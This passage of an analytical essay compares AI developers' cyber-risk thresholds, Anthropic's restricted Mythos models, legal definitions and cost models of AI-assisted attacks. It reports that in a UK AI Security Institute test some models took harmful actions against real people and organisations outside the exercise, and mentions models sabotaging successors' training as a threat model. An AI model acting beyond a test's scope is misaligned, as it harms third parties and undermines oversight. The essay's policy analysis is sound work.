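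Meta rated a model Critical if the model was the one thing that would make such a catastrophe possible, and High if it helped significantly without making the catastrophe possible. It would pause development of a Critical model, and withhold a High one from release, until it had reduced the risk.

Meta's baseline was therefore whatever people could already do without its model. With that baseline, the first company to build a model with some dangerous ability would have to call it Critical, while the second could argue that its own model gave people no new ability. Meta's threshold for zero-days also depends on the state of defence, so a model could drop below it without changing if defenders got better at finding and patching flaws.

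Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, specifies the attacker's skill level in its threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it materially helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive hacking, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon would not release such a model without suitable safeguards. Under this wording, a model that helped only a state's best specialists would not cross the threshold, even though those specialists can do the most damage.

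None of these companies specified a test score at which a model would reach the threshold. METR offered one in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for developers to adapt. Its example tier covers models that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own for no more than human experts would cost. METR would place a model in this tier once it can solve 50% of offensive challenges that take a median expert eight hours. The developer would need protection against most would-be thieves before building such a model, and identity checks on anyone using its advanced hacking abilities before releasing it.

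METR does not present the sample as its ideal policy. The eight-hour figure has the advantage of being testable, but a day's work by one expert is a small part of an operation like the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which took months.

| Rules | What triggers the threshold | Baseline | Size of harm | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Nothing for cyber | None for cyber | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Nothing specific to cyber |
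| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe harm | Harm expected without the model | "Severe", with no figure | Tighter security, and an approved safety case before general release |
| Meta, February 2025 | One of three outcomes | What is possible without the model | "Catastrophic", with no figure | No further development if Critical, no release if High, until the risk is lower |
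| Amazon, February 2025 | Help for a moderately skilled attacker in finding and exploiting new flaws | What that person could do without the model | No figure | Safeguards before release |
| METR's sample, November 2025 | Damaging attacks run by the model at or below the cost of experts | The cost of human experts | No figure | Stronger security before development, identity checks before release |

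OpenAI's rules stand out for putting numbers on severe harm and for reserving the top level for harm by a route with no ready precedent. None of the thresholds in the table requires the attack to be new. Meta's comes closest because the model has to make possible something that was not possible before, but that could be an old kind of attack.

### How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, reports that the model had reached the top of nearly all cybersecurity benchmarks. With little human steering, it could find zero-days in open-source and closed-source software and build working demonstration exploits for them. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by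 the law firm CMS, cites Anthropic's statement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser.

Anthropic limited access to a small group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were mostly major technology companies whose software many other services depend on, and the aim was to give defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic also ran filters to detect prohibited uses by the partners.

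No threshold required any of this. The notes *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* state that the decision came from a separate judgement about cyber risk, and Anthropic put its hacking tests in their own chapter of the system card, apart from the evaluations under the policy. The restriction resembled a measure in version 2.2 of the policy, but there Anthropic had said only that it would consider phased releases or tiers of access for models with advanced hacking skills. The 2026 rewrite had replaced that text.

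ARI, an American advocacy group, called Anthropic's decision to restrict its model responsible "yet ultimately voluntary", and saw little in current AI governance that would make the next developer do the same. It was also sceptical that written rules would have worked better, citing an allegation that OpenAI put release ahead of its own safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that had triggered the company's High level for cyber. If the allegation is right, OpenAI protected that model less than Anthropic protected one with no formal label. Two cases can't show which approach works better in general, and Anthropic could drop its voluntary restriction without breaking any rule.

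### From one restricted model to two versions

Anthropic soon released a model with this level of ability to the public. The next model came in two forms with identical parameters. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with filters that block a broad range of hacking requests, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic delayed general release until Fable 5's filters were ready, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report.

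Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Its summary gives a level or a risk rating for weapons, automated research and alignment, but for cyber it gives only comparisons with earlier Claude models. According to the summary, the new model equals or beats Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests and is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the reported ones.

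Anthropic sets its practical limits through filters. Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked, but still refuses other risky cyber work. Anthropic accepted that the filters would also block some harmless requests because it judged that the stronger model needed a wider safety margin. Business customers can use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs for a person to review. In effect, Anthropic allows everyone to look for flaws but restricts later stages of an attack, a distinction that is not in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

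Anthropic chooses safeguards for weaker models by comparing them with its other models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic explains that the model is significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gets safeguards similar to those on two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This is quick and avoids arguments over definitions, but outsiders cannot check the decision against a fixed standard, because the standard is whatever Anthropic chose for the last comparable model.

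Anthropic has come closest to a written cyber baseline in a draft framework for judging jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives people more than they can already get elsewhere, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources a harmful task needs. The draft's example, according to IT Brief New Zealand, is Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that identified the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal, but identifying it now counts as no gain because ordinary scanners and existing models can do the same.

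This baseline changes as new tools, including other AI models, become available, whereas OpenAI's example baseline stays at 2021. A moving baseline suits Anthropic's purpose of deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. It would work less well for rating whole models, because the rating would leave out help that earlier models already provide.

### Cyber in the August 2026 Risk Report

Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has published a Risk Report every few months that rates the overall danger from its models. The second, a 186-page report published in August, has no chapter on offensive hacking and no rating for it, as ai.rud.is points out. But what Mythos 5 did in a hacking test was the main reason for the report's most notable change, which raised the rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

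The UK's AI Security Institute ran the test with the usual safeguards off and deliberately gave the models internet access. In some runs, models took harmful actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic thought its formal arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but raised it as a precaution. Its September system card gives the same explanation, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

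Anthropic's policy therefore treats a cyberattack differently depending on who is behind it. A model attacking a company on its own initiative is evidence about misalignment and can change a formal rating, but the same attack directed by a criminal falls under none of the four thresholds, even though the victim would lose just as much. This is because Anthropic's misalignment threshold mainly concerns what the behaviour might lead to later, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successors, rather than the damage from the attack itself.

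### Do similar models get different labels?

Anthropic's policy has no cyber label for models, so any model that OpenAI calls High or Critical would have a different status if Anthropic had built it. A more useful test is to apply each company's wording to the same set of abilities. Mythos Preview is a good candidate because Anthropic described its abilities in some detail.

It would almost certainly reach OpenAI's High level, which a model can meet by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Whether it would reach Critical is less certain. Anthropic reported flaws in every major operating system and browser, which are hardened systems by most standards. But finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, a demonstration exploit may not work reliably in a real attack, and "little human steering" still means some human involvement.

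Meta's 2025 wording on zero-days fits Mythos Preview fairly well, at least until defenders have patched what the model can find. Whether the model was Critical or only High would depend on what rivals' models could do by then. Amazon's threshold depends on whether a moderately skilled person could get these results, and testing the model alone does not show how easy it is to use. Applying Google's threshold would require an estimate of the harm. So the same model might be High, Critical, or unlabelled, and in several cases the label would depend on facts about attackers or competitors.

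In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical capability level. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no comparable step for a model that is close to a level, since it dropped the low and medium ratings. Google would publicly flag a model just below the line, while OpenAI would assign it no level unless it chose to treat the model as High as a precaution.

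In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a very strong unreleased model. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release an internal system known only as Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal work or considered it too dangerous to release.

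Both companies kept their strongest model from the public, so the difference in their rules mattered more inside the companies than outside. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, and the company paused some of its training and testing until they met the new requirements. Anthropic had no cyber level that could force a similar pause, although its ratings for misalignment and automated research did cover Model 2. Nobody outside the two companies can say whether the models were equally good at hacking, so these events are weaker evidence than the comparison of texts.

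### How the law defines serious cyber risk

Two sets of legal rules now apply to most of these developers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with its AI Act. The Code names cyber offence as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

METR, whose sample policy follows the Code closely, defines the risk as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by making such attacks much easier to start or much more damaging. Both are forms of amplification. The definition has no separate class for new kinds of attack and gives no figure for the harm.

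The Code lets developers choose their own risk tiers, as long as they define at least one that their models have not yet reached, so companies' thresholds can continue to differ. The Code is more specific about protecting models from theft. By METR's account, it requires strong security only for models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The reasoning is presumably that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

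California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses the same harm threshold that OpenAI adopted in its Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in losses. But the law counts a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An attack as costly as NotPetya could count if a model ran it alone, but might fall outside the cyber part of the definition if a criminal group planned it and used the model as an assistant at each step.

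## When is a way of causing harm new, and when is it a stronger form of an old one?

People who disagree about whether AI creates new cyber risks often mean different things by "new". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that AI's hacking abilities can "create new risks entirely". Its examples include models that find new vulnerabilities and change tactics when defenders respond, both of which skilled people have done for decades. In CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*, US National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" and has only exposed old, neglected ones. The two views are compatible because the agenda is about what models can do, while Cairncross is talking about the weaknesses they find.

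### Five meanings of "new"

A way of causing harm can be new in at least five senses.

1. New technique: nobody on record has used the method before. To apply this, describe the method in the general terms a defender's handbook would use, and check whether the handbook already covers it.
2. New actor: the outcome was already possible, but only for people with more skill, staff or money. Name the outcome, the actor and the budget, and ask whether that actor could have managed it without the model.
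3. New scale or speed: the attack reaches more victims, or moves faster, than any before it. Pick one measure, such as the number of computers infected or the minutes from launch to effect, and compare it with the record.
4. New severity: the total harm to lives or money is greater than in any earlier cyberattack. A million tiny thefts might set a record for scale without coming near the record for severity.
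5. No human intent: nobody chose the harm or directed the steps that led to it. Go back through the decisions and look for a person who picked the target or wanted the result. Somebody who only switched the software on doesn't count.

The result of the technique test depends heavily on how detailed the description is. Almost no zero-day is new if it is described as "a programming error in a web browser", but every one is if the description names the exact flaw.

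Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, argues for taking new actors seriously in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), on his blog Schneier on Security. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but doing such damage took skill then. Ready-made tools later let people with little understanding attack systems too, and Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap between skill and ability much faster. He adds that years of training usually also give people a professional conscience, which is why few doctors commit murder, and people who get the ability without the training may lack that restraint.

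One reader replied under the essay that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is true if they all run the same tool, but less convincing if each has a model that can try something different when the first attempt fails.

In Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, Schneier worries most about an AI that exploits a system by accident, through a "solution" its designers never wanted, because the exploit might go unnoticed.

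### The same test on three cases

A worm is a program that spreads by itself through a flaw in widely used software, and one written with an AI model would have many precedents. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of machines, a sizeable share of the internet at the time. WannaCry and NotPetya are more recent examples.

Another case is a criminal group of five people who use a model to cut power to a region for several hours. Attackers widely thought to work for a state caused a similar outage in Ukraine in 2015.

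The last case is a research result about RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data. RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number, whose length in bits roughly indicates the key's strength. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had made two kinds of attack on old 1024-bit keys cheaper. In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

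The more concrete of the two results concerns forged digital signatures, which could make a file appear to come from someone who never signed it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery took the equivalent of 391 years on a single processor core, compared with 1,380 in another team's test in September. Two agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and finished in under four days, while the earlier test took five months. The improvement came mostly from better engineering of a known algorithm. The researchers used a simulated signing device and attacked no live system.

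The other result is theoretical. After a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, factoring each further 1024-bit key would take roughly one-thirtieth as much. Nobody has implemented the algorithm yet.

| Sense of "new" | Worm in widely used software | Five people cut a region's power | Cheaper attacks on 1024-bit RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | No | No | Mostly no for forgery; yes for factoring, but only on paper |
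| Actor | Not for a skilled individual; perhaps for a beginner | Yes | Depends on the price |
| Scale or speed | Only if it beats earlier worms, some of which infected millions of computers | No | Faster research, but no attack on anyone |
| Severity | Only above roughly $10 billion, the estimate for NotPetya | No | No harm so far |
| No human intent | No, if somebody releases it deliberately | No | No |

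The power cut is new only in who could cause it, and it is probably the case that would worry a government most. The people who lost power would have suffered no more than Ukrainians did in 2015. But many more groups could now cause one, and a government could no longer assume that anyone able to attack its grid also had a country to protect from retaliation.

Worms show that intent is often a matter of degree. The Morris worm's creator said he had not meant it to do damage, and NotPetya spread well beyond Ukraine. People launched both, but much of the harm was probably unplanned. A model that chose to attack without being asked would be a clearer case of harm that no person intended, whether or not its method was old.

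### The answer depends on the baseline

Even if two analysts use the same sense of "new", they can reach opposite answers by comparing the model with different baselines. They might choose a different year, actor or price.

The choice of baseline year matters because AI improves in small steps. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, also on Schneier's blog, Schneier and Barath Raghavan call Mythos Preview "a real but incremental step". They say models from a month or a year earlier might have found the same flaws, but models from five years earlier could not have. They warn of "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people overlook a huge change because they compare the present only with the recent past.

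A fixed year, such as the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses, avoids that problem but becomes less informative over time. Compared with 2021, almost any capable model of 2026, including those attackers can already download, offers them something new. A recent baseline is better for deciding whether releasing a particular model would make a difference, while an old one is better for judging how far the field has moved.

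Whether a harm is new depends just as much on who the attacker is. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring one 1024-bit key would take about $30 million of computing. An intelligence agency could pay that for a key it badly wanted, so the outcome would be new only for an attacker such as a small criminal gang, which is unlikely to have the money. The same paper describes how a team at the AI company Cognition factored a smaller RSA number in September 2026 for roughly $400,000, three weeks after its first prompt to a coding system. The AI contributed engineering but no new mathematics. It cut the calendar time by a factor of perhaps four to eight, which matters a lot to a small team and less to an agency with plenty of programmers.

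The most striking differences are in the amount of computing required. DeepMind's forgery took 3.5 times less computing than the September test. Antipov also reports an estimate that factoring the same key outright would take 500,000 to a million core-years, about 1,300 to 2,600 times more than the forgery. The larger ratio is a little unfair, because somebody who factors a key can forge as many signatures as they like, while DeepMind's attack produced one. But an analyst who cared only about getting a single forged signature could reasonably use it.

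How much the factoring result helps an attacker depends on how many keys they want. At $30 million each, a hundred keys would cost $3 billion. If the theoretical saving holds in practice, the preparation would cost about $30 million and each key another $1 million, for a total of $130 million. An attacker who wants only one key saves nothing. The result might therefore open up bulk attacks to a rich state while changing nothing for everyone else. Even the state would gain only where people still rely on keys that the US standards body NIST has long disallowed for new signatures.

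All of these comparisons require knowing what would have happened without AI, which is fairly easy to find out in a laboratory but much harder with real attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports rarely make it possible to attribute a change in attacks to AI with confidence, because the change may have an unrelated cause. A record number of intrusions in a given month would be new in scale, but it would not by itself show that AI caused the increase.

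### The case that more can become different

Well before models could hack much, Schneier predicted that AI would exploit systems at a speed, scale and scope never seen before. Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021) quotes him as saying, "It's not just a difference in degree; it's a difference in kind." The systems he meant included tax codes and financial rules as well as software.

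Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, explain how this might happen to software. Defenders have long assumed that they have time to install a patch after a flaw becomes known. That assumption fails if attackers can find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and attacks could then grow beyond what organisations can handle, alone or together.

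A modest increase in the number of flaws might be enough to change the kind of harm a company faces. Suppose a company can install 100 patches a week. If it needs 90, it keeps up. If it needs 110, it falls behind by 10 a week and has 520 outstanding after a year. An increase of less than a quarter has taken it from being nearly always up to date to never catching up. In *The 'Mythos Moment'*, profserious thinks the bottleneck in security has already moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

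Harm can also depend on how many victims are hit at once. After a ransomware attack, a hospital can send patients to its neighbours. If attackers disabled every hospital in a region on the same night, no neighbouring hospital could take them. Twenty attacks in one night would probably kill more people than twenty spread over a year, even if they used the same software against the same hospitals. Repairs would also take longer, because there are only so many specialists who can rebuild a network.

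Speed alone is a fairly weak example of a new harm, because attacks have outpaced human defenders before. In January 2003, a worm called SQL Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, too quickly for anyone to stop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks" that would also compromise systems before human defenders could respond. Slammer clogged networks, but it could not make decisions. An attack that could look around inside thousands of companies and work out what to break in each, all within ten minutes, would have no close precedent.

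*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that most of the literature treats AI as a "force multiplier" for existing practices and so overlooks catastrophic risks. It also argues that states may want autonomous cyber agents because threatening to wreck infrastructure is a powerful means of coercion. This motive is plausible, though the restraint that states have mostly shown so far is some evidence against it. The motive also doesn't establish that the risk is different in kind, since states could threaten each other's power grids before they had AI.

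### The case that "unprecedented" is only the far end of a scale

Most people who resist talk of a new kind of threat focus on methods. Mindplex's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* points out that Mythos Preview follows the ordinary steps of offensive security, only much faster, and "did not discover a new kind of weakness". *Taking the Myth Out of Claude Mythos*, from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, considers the model a real change in how people discover flaws, but also warns against treating it as something entirely new. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes cyber offence as an existing threat that AI may make worse.

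Official advice also suggests that AI attacks work by familiar principles. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reports that the security agencies of five English-speaking countries expect frontier AI to be "fundamentally transforming" both attack and defence. Yet Schneier observes that security professionals have been giving all of the agencies' advice for years or decades. That advice would be a strange response to attacks that worked by some unfamiliar principle.

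Those who see a difference of degree also have an answer to the problem of patches piling up, which is that the number of flaws may be finite. *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, by mtslive, draws this idea from the security expert Dan Geer, who once asked whether the flaws in software could be counted like frogs in a pond. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. From this, mtslive concludes that flaws are finite, though some people concluded that they must be endless. Endless flaws would have been more believable, mtslive argues, if the model had found a thousand that old.

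OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, though, so OpenBSD is weak evidence about the software in a hospital scanner. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws. The argument is strongest for widely used software that changes slowly and has people paid to maintain it.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an online essay, predicts the same long-run outcome for a slightly different reason. It argues that AI lets people search code thoroughly instead of sampling it, which should eventually favour defenders, although 2026 and 2027 will be "bumpy" because patches are installed slowly. Schneier and Raghavan also expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, at least for phones, browsers and big internet services that can update themselves. They are less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems, and think there may be a few years of constant hacks.

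The other side is worried about a few bad years. A long-run advantage for defenders doesn't undo a catastrophe in the second year, and industrial equipment that can't be patched may stay vulnerable until it is replaced. Schneier seems to accept this. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he predicts that defenders will benefit more in the long run but calls the interim "kind of scary".

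Schneier predicted a difference in kind in 2021 and called Mythos incremental in 2026, but these positions are compatible. A model's ability can improve in small steps while the damage stays low for a long time and then jumps, as it does for the company that needs 110 patches and can install 100. The people who stress continuity are mostly right about the models, but that doesn't mean the harm will grow gradually too.

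A further reply is that harm changes in kind at a different level of hacking ability for each victim. A large bank may never reach that point, and a small hospital may have reached it before AI arrived. If so, a company that draws one line for a model is choosing a convenient point on a scale. That seems correct, but the company can still choose the point sensibly by looking at how many important organisations would fall behind attackers at once.

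### Can the ability be new when the harm is not?

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found these flaws in the mathematics, whereas the flaws it had earlier found in cryptographic software were programmers' mistakes. Neither attack affected any system in use.

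A more serious example followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed" and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They have not published their methods.

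So a model can do something new without yet harming anyone, though this ability is already forcing a great many organisations to replace their cryptography sooner than they had planned. The potential harm is also much larger than with 1024-bit RSA. A flaw in shared mathematics could affect everyone who relies on it at the same time, not only the users of one company's program.

An attack can also do great harm without any new ability. NotPetya did record damage with a leaked exploit for a flaw that had already been patched, so someone watching only for new abilities would have had little reason to expect it.

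A developer has to tie its threshold to a model's abilities, because those are what it can test before release. Harm also depends on who gets the model, what they want and how quickly everyone else patches. Waiting to observe harm would defeat the purpose of the threshold, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that net-new risks may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. A year without such harm is a poor reason to relax a threshold. *AI Security Priorities* says that a way of exploiting a flaw might go unused for years and then become catastrophic when the infrastructure or the attackers' motives change.

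But the developer should choose which abilities to test by the harm they could lead to, and technical novelty is a poor guide to harm. Ranking by novelty would put the work on 1024-bit RSA above a technically ordinary program that let one gang attack two thousand hospitals in a week. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that thresholds focused on rare and spectacular abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched network from start to finish, may miss gradual improvements in common methods that shift the balance between attack and defence. It recommends dividing a threshold into smaller parts, monitoring them together and linking each to several possible attacks.

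Of the five senses of "new", a new actor probably deserves the most weight in that choice. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* attributes the small number of attacks on critical infrastructure to restraint by states, and says AI may soon let groups that answer to nobody carry out large and sophisticated attacks. If that is right, the main barrier to such attacks could disappear even if the techniques stayed the same. A company that reserved its strictest safeguards for new techniques would then apply them too late.

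## How much does AI help change an attacker's costs and chances?

Whether a model opens a new pathway for an attacker or only speeds up an old one depends on which part of the attack it helps with. We can estimate this roughly by treating an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, so their times add up and their chances of success multiply.

### Times add, chances multiply

In a hypothetical example, an operation takes 100 days, and one stage accounts for 60 of them. An AI model cuts that stage to 3 days, making it 20 times faster. The other stages still take 40 days, so the whole operation takes 43 days and is only about 2.3 times faster. Even if the model finished the stage instantly, the operation would be only 2.5 times faster.

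The time an attacker saves from a 20-fold speed-up on one hacking task depends on how much of the whole attack that task takes up. The speed-up can also move the bottleneck. If it cuts one stage from 60 days to 3 and the rest of the attack takes 40 days, eliminating that stage entirely would save only 3 more days, while halving the time for everything else would save 20.

Suppose an attack has five stages. Four of them succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds half the time, so the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). If a model raises the fifth stage from 50% to 95%, the whole attack succeeds 62% of the time. Raising one of the other stages from 90% to 100% would bring the total to only 36%.

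A less skilled attacker who cannot do the fifth stage at all will never succeed, however good they are at the other four. If a model raises their chance at that stage from zero to 50%, their chance of completing the whole attack rises from zero to 33%. This is about the same gain in percentage points as the skilled attacker's, but the skilled attacker could already cause the harm. For the less skilled attacker, the model opens a pathway that was already available to others. The gain can't be expressed as a multiple because the starting chance is zero.

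The stage-by-stage model leaves out much of what real attackers do, such as overlapping stages, going around obstacles and retrying after failures. Retries matter particularly with AI because it makes them cheap. An attacker who can make up to three independent tries at a stage with a 50% chance of success gets through 87.5% of the time, even if the AI is no better than a person at any single try. This advantage shrinks if failed attempts alert the defender.

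### Similar averages, different dangers

A year's expected loss is the number of attempts that year multiplied by the chance of success and the loss per success. The table compares two invented cases.

| | Many small attacks | One rare event |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,000 attempts, 5% succeed, $2 million each | 0.1% chance a year of losing $300 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $0.3 billion |
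| With AI | 10,000 attempts, 10% succeed, $2 million each | 1% chance a year of losing $300 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $2 billion | $3 billion |

The average losses from the small attacks and the rare event both grow tenfold and end up at a similar size, but the harm is distributed differently. The small attacks cost roughly $2 billion every year, spread over about a thousand victims, and would take a century to add up to $200 billion. The rare event costs nothing in most years, but the chance of it happening at least once in ten years rises from 1% to nearly 10%, and a single occurrence would exceed OpenAI's bar for severe harm.

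OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" leaves open whether the term means a year's total or a single event. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that is right and severe harm means a year's total, ordinary crime meets the threshold without help from new models, and a developer would have to look at how much its model adds. If severe harm means a single event, no known attack has come close to the threshold.

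*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates how much yearly harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add and compares the result with the $1 billion benchmark in California's SB 53, which the law applies to a single incident. The paper tries three figures for the harm that cyberattacks already cause each year: $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. An increase of 1% on the lowest figure, or 0.1% on the highest, would reach $1 billion. A widely used model that helped criminals only slightly could therefore add $1 billion in yearly harm even if no single attack cost more than a few million dollars.

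The calculation also treats extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones. This is a reasonable way to estimate amplified harm, but it leaves out attacks that nobody carries out today.

Total yearly loss is a suitable measure for OpenAI's High threshold, which is about a greater volume of familiar attacks, while the loss from a single event suits the Critical threshold better. A developer could avoid ambiguity about which measure applies by setting one limit on the added yearly loss and another on the chance of a single loss above a given size.

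### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk to society that a model adds beyond the risk from existing technology. Uplift is how much the model helps a particular actor. A model might give great uplift to people who never attack anyone, and so add little marginal risk.

The idea became prominent in the debate over models that anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compared the risk from such models with the risk from closed models and older tools such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

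1. Specify the threat, including who would do what to whom.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the model adds.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 3 and 5 are easy to forget. A model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds less risk if existing filters stop them, and a model that finds a flaw adds less risk if the owner can fix it quickly.

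Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and cited automated vulnerability detection as a case where the added risk was low. They made that judgement two years before Mythos Preview, and it would be hard to defend now. They expected their assessment to change as models and defences developed.

Measuring marginal risk one release at a time also misses the cumulative increase, which is known as the shifting-baseline problem. If each of ten successive models raises expected losses by 20% over the one before, losses end up about six times as high.

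### Google's attempt to measure falling costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the stage model to costs. They argue that the main danger is a "cost collapse", in which AI makes the most expensive stages, such as finding zero-days, cheap enough for poorly resourced groups. They propose that researchers track this as economists track inflation, by repeatedly measuring the costs of a "basket of cyber goods", or set of typical attacks, as models improve.

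The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, based on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and incident data from Google's security teams. They looked for bottlenecks in the timelines of real intrusions and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. Then they tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that matched the bottlenecks.

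The model solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded most often at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities. They also warned that most tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected stages such as evasion, where models might help sooner.

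Models have improved so much since then that the scores are now out of date, but the method's weaknesses remain. Its main results are solve rates, which don't measure an attacker's costs. A model that solves 40% of evasion puzzles does not make evasion 40% cheaper, and estimating the change in cost from the solve rate takes expert judgement. The researchers also selected attacks partly because they were common, which leaves little room for new kinds of attack, even though the paper lists "novel risks from autonomous systems" among the dangers.

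### SaferAI's estimates in dollars

Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, estimated yearly losses from cyberattacks using nine risk models. The models cover attackers ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to top state teams that steal military secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

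Their baseline for one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms, before AI, looks like this:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is an attempt's chance of getting through all nine steps that can fail. Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, and some have 90%. On these figures, an AI model that raised the chance of success at only the weakest step from 50% to 95% would nearly double the yearly loss, to about $195 million.

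The formula is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. The researchers estimated 10 groups by starting with about 700 criminals and gangs who rent ransomware from its makers, then applying a series of rough proportions. Their plausible range is 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Two of those methods assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4%. Better data may not exist, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't notice them.

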